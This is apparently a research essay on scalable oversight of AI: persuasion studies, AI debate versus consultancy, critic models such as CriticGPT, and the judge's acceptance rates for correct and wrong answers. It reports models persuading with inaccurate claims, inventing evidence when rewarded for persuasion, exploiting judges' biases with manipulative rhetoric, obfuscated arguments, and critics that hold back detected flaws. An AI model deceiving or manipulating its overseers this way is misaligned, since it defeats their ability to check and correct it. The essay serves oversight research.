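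Some of Claude's advantage may have come from how confident it sounded. Claude wrote 70 words in a typical chat, compared with 14 for a human persuader, and used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often. When Liu and colleagues analysed all the language features they had tested together, only the frequency of these words statistically accounted for part of the difference between Claude and humans. They warn that these words may accompany something else that persuades people. Hedging made no measurable difference in Liu and colleagues' study, but in a 2025 study at UC Irvine, people generally overestimated how accurate language models were, and phrases expressing uncertainty could help them judge this better.

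The quiz is limited as evidence of a trend because it compares AI with people, not older models with newer ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 come from about the same time, and both are now several generations old. The researchers also told the models which wrong answers to defend, and models may argue differently for mistakes they make on their own.

### Changing political opinions

A 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues covered many more models. It tested 19 language models on 707 political topics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. According to The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information instead of using psychological tricks*, models became more persuasive with scale, but slowly, with ten times more computing power in training adding 1.59 percentage points to the change in people's opinions.

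Training after that stage mattered more. Two differently trained versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. Using a reward model to select the most convincing replies added 2.32 points on average, about as much as the trend would predict from nearly 30 times more computing power. With such methods, a small, eight-billion-parameter model could match GPT-4o. A model's persuasiveness therefore depends heavily on what its developer rewards, and its size or general ability is a poor guide to how persuasive it is.

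The most effective instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence, which made models 27% more convincing than a basic prompt did. Each additional factual claim added about 0.3 points. Personalising the arguments to the listener added less than one point.

But many of the claims were false. Across more than 91,000 conversations, the average accuracy score was 77 out of 100, and the most persuasive models scored much lower. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its statements were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive setup made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate. Newer models weren't always more accurate. More than 30% of GPT-4.5's statements were inaccurate, a higher share than for the much older GPT-3.5.

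This fits the account of how training for approval goes wrong. When listeners can't check each claim, a model gains approval by making more claims, and it becomes less accurate. In the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues, a model rewarded for persuading a juror also began to invent more evidence. Neither result shows that people were worse at rejecting the false claims than the true ones.

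### Which stage of training makes a model persuasive?

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tried to separate the effects of different kinds of training. They began with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from which an earlier developer had removed most of the tendency to refuse requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. In a third stage, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had changed readers' minds more.

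The 835 American participants each read texts on ten divisive issues, such as whether to abolish the penny or expand the Supreme Court. Different groups read texts from the model after each stage, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts. The researchers measured each person's opinions before and after reading, and reported differences between groups in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference in opinion change |
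|---|---|
| Training on persuasive arguments, compared with conspiracy training alone | 0.30 |
| Adding preference training, compared with persuasive arguments alone | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, compared with neutral text | −0.01 |

The preference stage most resembles RLHF, and it added almost nothing to persuasiveness. This seems to count against the idea that training on human preferences makes models more persuasive, and to conflict with the British study, in which reward models helped.

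However, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose among replies that the model had just produced, so it could pick whichever worked best, while Dalmiere and colleagues trained on a fixed set of arguments from the same collection the model had already learned to imitate. Their model never produced new arguments during training, so it got no feedback on which ones worked. With about 167 people per group, their experiment also could not rule out a modest benefit of up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 did no better than neutral text either, which suggests that single written messages on these topics may be a weak test, especially since the British study found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

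### Why opinion change says little about checking

A question such as whether to expand the Supreme Court has no answer key. If a reader moves ten points towards a proposal, we can't count this as accepting a correct answer or a wrong one, so we can't use the result to calculate a or b. Researchers who fact-check individual claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, would also have to ask participants which claims they believed, since a person might reject three false claims in a conversation and still change her mind because of the other fifteen.

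The survey participants also have a different task from someone judging AI answers. Someone reading about online education may be happy to reconsider a loosely held opinion, and she loses nothing if she is misinformed. An annotator checking a program or a medical answer has a specific question to settle and may be able to run a test or look something up. That could make her much harder to fool, or it could make little difference, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where programmers' own tests often failed to expose the trained model's errors.

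Persuasion research shows that models have the relevant skill, since a model that can persuade people on any political topic can presumably also write a good defence of a wrong answer. How much that skill raises b, and whether a rises with it, depends on the question and on what the judge can check.

### The missing measurements

The false positive rates that researchers have measured don't establish a trend, because the studies differ in more than the model they used. People accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers that a trained Llama 2 model gave about stories, 46% of the wrong answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet defended in a quiz, and between 10% and 40% in the survey by Zhou and colleagues. Claude is much more capable than Llama 2, so the first two rates alone would suggest that people catch more errors as models improve. But the readers of the stories had three minutes and a long text,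 while the quiz takers had a chat partner and their own general knowledge. The studies also differ in how hard the questions were, how much the judges were paid and where the wrong answers came from. Any of these differences could outweigh the effect of a better model.

Consultancy experiments vary the persuader's skill more deliberately, and in some of them consultants grow more persuasive when they are wrong, but they too test particular models at one time. Researchers lack repeated measurements of people's false positive rate as new models come out, including those of 2026, on questions of matched difficulty and with judges who have the same time, tools and incentives. They also need the acceptance rate for correct answers, because a rise in the false positive rate matters much less if people also accept correct answers more often.

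## Does letting a second AI argue the other side help people find the truth?

When researchers measured how well readers, programmers and quiz takers judged a model's answers, nobody argued against the model. If it left out a scene that counted against its answer, the judge had to notice the omission herself. In a debate, a second AI has the job of pointing out such omissions. It is as capable as the first and wins only if the judge rejects the first AI's answer. The judge then only has to recognise a flaw she has been shown, which is usually easier than finding it, so she doesn't need to be as capable as either AI.

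If adding an opponent works, it lowers b, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, without much reducing a, the rate at which she accepts correct ones. The approval gap would then persist even as models became better at arguing, and the argument for a ceiling would fail.

### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs to debate each other before a human judge, in a game where one AI's gain is the other's loss. To work out how much such a judge could establish, they used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. In their analogy, the judge is an algorithm with limited time, and the problems she can settle depend on the help she gets.

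| Help for the judge | Problems she can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | P, problems she can solve quickly herself | Adding up a bill |
| One AI supplies an answer with supporting evidence | NP, problems whose solutions she can check quickly | A completed Sudoku |
| Two AIs debate and both play perfectly | PSPACE, problems a computer can solve with limited memory, though perhaps only in an enormous time | Which player wins from a given position in Go, with a limit on the number of moves |

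Mathematicians widely believe, but haven't proved, that each class is larger than the one above it.

One example in the 2018 paper is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. Bob disputes the total, so Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and she says 95 up to 500 and 75 above it. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong. Bob picks the upper half, which really contains 73, and Alice has to split that half in turn. After at most ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. For example, Alice might have to claim that 731 is prime, and Bob replies that it is 17 times 43. The judge checks that one multiplication and knows the total was wrong. If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had no false part to pick.

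The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge's final verdict is reliable. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, made the first assumption more realistic with a protocol in which the AI arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if its computing time is limited. The assumption about the judge is harder to relax. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of this kind define the correct answer as whatever the human judges to be correct. This definition rules out the systematic errors that judge hacking exploits.

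For people, the proposal rests on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. This assumption holds for primes because every false total contains a false part and the smallest parts are easy to check. A false answer about a medical treatment may not contain a false part, and even its smallest parts may be hard to check.

### What the judge has to be able to do

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe two AIs helping a traveller choose a holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The AI that favours Alaska objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and its opponent replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller may have known neither fact, but she can weigh them once she hears them. If the debaters are good at predicting which objections would succeed, she can also infer that the AI that favours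 Alaska has used its best one, and that the objections it left out, such as the heat in Bali, are probably no stronger.

Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. It would help a biased judge who is willing to correct herself, and it would guide a judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look. But if a judge readily accepts anything that fits her prejudices, the AIs will compete to exploit them. Irving and Askell therefore think debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and makes matters worse for those below it, though they call the threshold only an intuition. They proposed measuring people's ability in experiments where human volunteers played the AIs, since the models of 2019 could not yet hold such debates.

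### Judges who cannot see the story

Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns between human debaters didn't help people answer hard questions about long stories. Michael and colleagues (2023) then hid the story from the judge but not the debaters, and found that debate between people worked better than consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 study got no positive results with language models as debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues also hid the text from the judge, but they focused on AI debaters.

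The questions came from science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, and each had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the arguments. A program marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. In the consultancy version, one copy argued for a single answer, which was correct half the time, and had as many words as the two debaters combined.

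With two possible answers and an even split between correct and wrong assignments, a judge's accuracy also gives the approval gap:

accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2, so a − b = 2 × accuracy − 1

In a debate, a is how often the judge sides with the debater who has the correct answer, and b is how often she sides with the other debater.

| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate | Approval gap, consultancy | Approval gap, debate |
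|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 56 points | 76 points |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 8 points | 52 points |

Debate cut the 21 human judges' share of wrong verdicts from 22% to 12%. In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored 89% on the harder questions in this collection, but Khan and colleagues selected clear-cut questions, on which they expect such readers to do better. The judges' accuracy rose to 94% on verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence, which covered 65% of the questions. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

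Most of the judges' mistakes after a debate happened because the AI with the correct answer had made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotations. In consultancy, most happened because the judges failed to draw out passages that a consultant with the wrong answer was keeping back. Zhang and colleagues report that the human consultants of 2023 also often misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence. A judge can't easily ask for evidence they don't know is missing, but an opponent who has read the story can supply it.

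### Why persuasion helped debates and hurt consultancies

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive. They had a model write several versions of each argument, and another model, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to convince the judge. The procedure didn't use the correct answers, so it resembles a mild form of approval-based training. They produced 20 debaters of different skill and a large set of consultants by varying the underlying model and the amount of selection.

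More persuasive debaters led judges to the right answer more often, but more persuasive consultants led them to it less often. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones, while consultants improved more at defending wrong answers.

The researchers rated the debaters with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and gave each debater one rating for correct answers and another for wrong ones. If the advantage is the correct side's rating minus the wrong side's,

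chance that the correct side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−advantage / 400))

Accuracy is 64% when the side arguing for the correct answer has a 100-point advantage, 76% at 200 points and 88% at 350. Because accuracy depends only on this difference, more skilful argument raises it only if it helps the correct answer more than the wrong one, as it did in these debates.

Consultancy has no such balance, because the judge can accept a persuasive case for either answer. If a consultant always won, the judge would be right exactly half the time, whichever answers it had to defend. Judges must therefore lose some accuracy as consultants approach that point, just as a and b converge when both approach 100%. Khan and colleagues suspect another cause: the models had already been through RLHF and were good at arguing for correct answers, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones,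 including by deception.

The contrast is the best evidence that persuasive skill doesn't have to work against the judge, but it has limits. Only AI models judged the comparisons across skill levels. The human judges heard only one strong pair of debaters, so their results confirm that debate beats consultancy but not that more persuasion makes debate better. Picking the best of several drafts also puts much less pressure on a judge than training does, so these results don't establish what happens when models train against their judge.

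The verified quotations also mattered. When Khan and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy, because models defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Quotations alone gave higher accuracy than quotations with argument. Much of the benefit therefore depended on a tool that exposed invented evidence. The researchers expect that without such a tool, a debater could make up a story in which its answer was right.

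### When the judge has the same material

Hiding the text also makes it easier for debate to help, because the debaters' quotes give the judge new information. Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage on some tasks by asking AI judges questions that involved no hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate still generally beat consultancy there, but didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Stronger debaters still made judges more accurate, though by less than in the story experiments. Carro and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

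Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text, using both people and AI models as judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well. In one pair, the false statement said that American policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s supported exploratory research, and the true one said that it restricted an existing market. Someone who thinks that such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement. Each judge chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

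| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges probably knew the facts already, so debate could add little and could confuse them. The small Gemma model did worse after reading arguments from two capable opponents than after reading nothing, which is what we would expect if debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability. A developer who wants to replace human judges with a cheaper model can't assume that debate will make up for the model's weaker judgment.

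The people in the study did better after a debate, with their accuracy rising from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change well within chance. The final figures correspond to approval gaps of about 15 points for debate and slightly below zero for consultancy. The consultant's argument made people more confident but gave them no usable information about whether it was right.

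The nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could easily be luck, because the groups were small. The study split 507 participants across five conditions, and the percentages fit groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. The debate group also started below chance, so answering at random the second time would have raised its accuracy to 50%, which accounts for over half of its improvement. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having experts in each field verify them.

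Pooling verdicts looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several people who had read a debate, giving confident votes more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes, since a majority that shares a misconception will outvote everyone else. Panels of AI judges made from a single model had this problem, and enlarging them from three judges to seven brought no significant gain.

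### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

In all these experiments, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real assistant chooses its own answer and is usually right. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has therefore argued that debate should have to beat a stronger baseline called "open consultancy", in which an AI trained to be as convincing as possible chooses which answer to defend.

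Suppose a judge accepts an argument for the correct answer 60% of the time and an argument for the wrong answer 48% of the time. If a coin flip decides which answer the consultant must argue for, the judge is right 56% of the time, and consultancy looks nearly useless. But an AI that had learned these rates and could choose its side would always argue for the correct answer, because the judge accepts it more often. The developer could then use the AI's choice as the final answer and be right every time. If the rates were reversed, the AI would always choose the wrong answer. Whether open consultancy succeeds on a question therefore depends on whether the approval gap is positive or negative, even if the gap is small.

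Roger points out that ordinary RLHF is very close to this arrangement. The low accuracies under assigned consultancy therefore understate what approval-based training can achieve with a noisy judge. The worry about persuasive errors depends on how many questions have a negative gap, which those accuracies don't measure.

Akbir Khan, who led the story experiments, disputes the idea that true arguments will be more convincing when the judge hears them alone. Khan replied that he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and that a judge who isn't an expert might accept either one. In a debate, she has to compare the two arguments and choose one, so they can't both convince her nearly 100% of the time, as they can in consultancy, where she hears only one.

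The coin toss is also useful because it directly tests whether a judge can tell right from wrong. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge who agreed with everything would score 90% whether or not she could tell the difference. Kenton and colleagues also tried open consultancy, and judges did somewhat better with it than with debate. That result is hard to interpret, since a judge gets credit for trusting a model that is usually right.

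### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

A second speaker helps only if the judge responds to the substance of what both say. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had thought them guilty. Both AIs had to stick to the facts of the story, which the judges had not read. Of the 68 debates, 64 were versions in which one side used a rhetorical style aimed at a known weakness in human judgment, while its opponent's words were unchanged. The side using that style accused the real culprit in half of these 64 debates. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

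Compared with no manipulation, manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving the rhetoric from one side to the other therefore changes a side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own, so it isn't clear from this study which styles work.

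Liu and colleagues also kept a manipulated version of a debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on an AI, not of rhetoric in general. The result is still relevant to training, which similarly selects for whatever has worked.

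A shift of this size does more damage where debate was less accurate to begin with. If it helped only the wrong side, it would lower accuracy in the story experiments from 88% to roughly 79%, which still leaves a large approval gap. In the study by Carro and colleagues, accuracy would fall from 57.6% to about 49%, eliminating the gap. But only one side used the rhetoric in these debates. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might largely cancel out, unless the tricks worked better for false claims than for true ones.

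Judges were right 63% of the time when the AI with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a result that got less attention but may be more worrying. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But they used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each, so it could also be that two of the stories were easier. Either way, the two figures average 52%, barely better than chance. The stories contained plenty of evidence that both sides could interpret in their favour, but no single quotation that would settle the matter.

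Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they were asked to identify it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations, such as motive. Directing judges to physical evidence might therefore help, but the study didn't test this.

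### When neither side can find the flaw

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a different problem, called obfuscated arguments, that could keep even a careful, unbiased judge from finding the truth. Suppose Alice claims that a bridge design is safe and supports the claim with 100 calculations, each depending on the one before. One contains an error, but neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob has good reason to think the bridge is unsafe, but when the judge asks him where the mistake is, he can only guess, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

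In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. Here he would have to redo an enormous amount of work to find the error, while Alice could produce the faulty argument with little work. The judge could reject any long argument that she can't check in full, but then she would also reject a sound set of 100 calculations, which looks the same to her. Whichever rule the judge adopts, she treats sound and faulty arguments alike, so the approval gap on such questions is close to zero.

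Dividing the work among many judges doesn't obviously solve this. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge assessed only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is, not which one is false. Alice may then challenge one of his estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues about that smaller claim. For the bridge, Bob can put each calculation at 99%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so he can doubt the conclusion without locating the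 mistake. Alice doesn't know which estimate is wrong, so she can't gain by challenging one.

They count a debate protocol as successful if Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium, meaning whenever neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. They show that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, provided that the argument for the true answer is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn its conclusion. Several independent lines of evidence for the same claim would normally be stable. A sound chain of 100 calculations would not, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% takes the conclusion from certain to improbable. The protocol therefore protects judges from obfuscated arguments but leaves out some true claims whose only proof is long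 and fragile.

The guarantee also depends on a person correctly judging the small claims that end the debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. A debater that can choose how to break up a claim can steer the debate towards the kind of small claim that people tend to get wrong.

### Asking the AIs to settle their own disagreement

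If the judge is too weak to compare two expert arguments, another option is to give her less to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that starts with two AIs that have given different answers, at least one of them correct. Each AI looks for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ, rather than defending its answer to the end. It reconsiders its answer in light of the crux, then keeps it or adopts the other one. The exchange stops when they agree or run out of turns, and the judge reads the transcript and gives a verdict. On three sets of expert-level questions, AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

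Jiang and colleagues also explain when the method should win. If the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the AIs agree, then roughly

accuracy = T + q × D

where T is the share of cases in which the AIs agree on the correct answer, D is the share in which they still disagree, and q is the judge's chance of picking the correct side of a disagreement. In a debate the AIs never agree, so accuracy is simply q. Suppose the AIs agree on the correct answer in 50% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20% and remain divided in 30%, and the judge picks correctly 55% of the time. Her accuracy rises from 55% to 66.5%. With the same q in both settings, cooperation beats debate whenever the AIs, once they agree, are right more often than the judge would be.

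That condition is plausible for capable models that are trying to find the answer, and Jiang and colleagues assume that their AIs are broadly doing so. The researchers accept that a dishonest model would defeat their method as easily as it would defeat debate. Even if the AIs start out honest, rewarding them for the judge's approval could undermine the assumption. The judge accepts almost everything the AIs agree on, so they earn nearly the same reward for agreeing on a wrong answer as on a correct one.

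## Can AI critics and easier-to-check answers keep people's judgments reliable?

Critique assistance may help a judge without a debate between two AIs. She sees an AI-written list of flaws in the answer, in the hope that she can confirm a flaw she couldn't have found herself.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether a file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code, objected that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer might never have thought of a folder called "/safedir-private", but she can confirm the objection in seconds. CriticGPT also warned that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities, and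 the reviewer would have to recognise that this complaint matters much less.

Whether the critic helps depends on both kinds of objection. Take a judge who accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones when she works alone. Among the wrong answers she would have accepted, the critic names a real flaw in a share c, and she confirms it with probability r. Among the correct answers she would have accepted, it invents a flaw in a share f, and she believes it with probability g. Then

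new b = b × (1 − c × r)

new a = a × (1 − f × g)

In this hypothetical example, the good critic has c = 0.6 and f = 0.3, and the careful judge has r = 0.8 and g = 0.2. Each later row changes only what it names.

| Situation | a | b | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Good critic, careful judge | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Critic misses most flaws (c = 0.1) | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
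| Critic invents flaws in most correct answers (f = 0.9) | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Judge believes every objection (r = g = 1) | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

A judge who believes every criticism catches more errors but rejects so many correct answers that the gap is no wider than before. If the critic misses most flaws, she does slightly worse than she would alone. The formula also leaves out the risk that she will trust an answer more when the critic has found nothing serious.

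### Flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries by imitating human-written criticisms. Reviewers then listed every flaw they could find in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight model-written criticisms that they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They also rated model-written summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

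To test whether reviewers simply adopted whatever the model suggested, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help. The summary writers judged 73% of objections valid when reviewers worked alone and 71% when they had help. So the model's help barely changed the share of invalid objections, but reviewers who had it still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The reviewers listed flaws and gave ratings but didn't accept or reject answers, so the study doesn't provide the rates a and b.

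Saunders and colleagues also asked whether criticism keeps up as models improve, which matters for the argument that persuasive errors will eventually overwhelm the judge. The models they tested are now old, but the larger ones wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which reviewers found nothing wrong rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. Some of this increase came from better summaries, but even when reviewers had found a flaw, critics had more trouble pointing one out in a larger model's summary.

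The larger models were also better critics, and this effect was stronger. They wrote helpful criticisms of their own flawed summaries more often than smaller models did of theirs. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes this as scale improving critique writing more than summary writing. The pattern was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetising. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to consider it a fundamental trend, and they didn't know whether it would persist after reinforcement learning.

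They also found that models could detect flaws without putting them into words. In one test, a model chose the best of several summaries using its own estimate of whether each was flawed. In another, people chose based on how serious a flaw the model's criticism had pointed out. The model's estimates led to better choices, and the difference did not appear to shrink in larger models. A critic can therefore leave out a flaw that it has in some sense detected.

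### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues needed code with errors in known places to train CriticGPT, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and describe each one. Contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on those rankings with RLHF.

The human reviewers in the comparison came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years of Python experience, took about 50 minutes per program and could run the code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. The critics even caught about 54% of the bugs when a separate classifier, trained to detect altered code, was most confidently wrong. On errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues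 attribute the human reviewers' weaker results mostly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and to the difficulty of some bugs.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. The researchers therefore tested teams in which a contractor edited a critique written by CriticGPT. Contractors often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques but more than people's.

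A longer list of objections is more likely to include the real bug, but also an invented one. The researchers could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because running RLHF separately for each setting was too expensive. They also warn that critics may introduce consistent errors of their own into people's verdicts, which could make RLHF work worse.

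In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the critic did, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted objections that were wrong.

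In the most direct test of human accuracy, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed the official tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Comments from an early critic on both solutions didn't help significantly. The researchers suspect a mismatch in effort, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution to such hard problems, while the critic made only one attempt at each critique and couldn't spot the bugs. The same mismatch could arise in training, where a model makes many attempts at an answer and keeps what the judge rewards.

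### When does a critic improve a judge's verdicts?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when criticism works. They used AI judges and tasks with known answers: 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. A strong model, the proposer, gave a solution and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers call this debate, but it is closer to critique assistance because the critic doesn't have to oppose the proposer. They compared it with open consultancy, in which the proposer had no critic.

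Judges saw the whole problem and the proposed solution in both versions. The researchers scored their verdicts with macro-F1, which takes "correct" and "incorrect" as two labels, computes

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

for each label, and averages the two results. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 80% accurate, but her F1 is 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", for an average of only 0.44.

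Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of models. They also reviewed transcripts to find how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself. The last two columns give this rate.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
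| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. The approval gap widened by about as much, because the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Without a critic, the proposer's arguments made judges more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. The critic gave judges something concrete to check, such as an input on which the program would fail.

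The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depended partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mainly because that prompt improved the judge's performance without the critic.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when seeing only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges tended to summarise the critics' opinions instead of testing them. Since both pairings failed both conditions, the experiment can't show how much each condition matters.

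The first condition weakens a common argument for critics, which is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In all five pairings the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at finding them, but in two the critic didn't help. The critic's usefulness depended on whether it could give the judge information that the judge couldn't already work out.

Judges in the successful pairings ended up scoring within three points of the critic. This suggests that a good critic raises the judge roughly to its own level, but it also means that the judge adopts the critic's mistakes. In this experiment, the critic mostly erred by failing to object to wrong solutions, which did little additional harm. A critic that tended to invent flaws, as CriticGPT did, could make a judge reject more correct answers.

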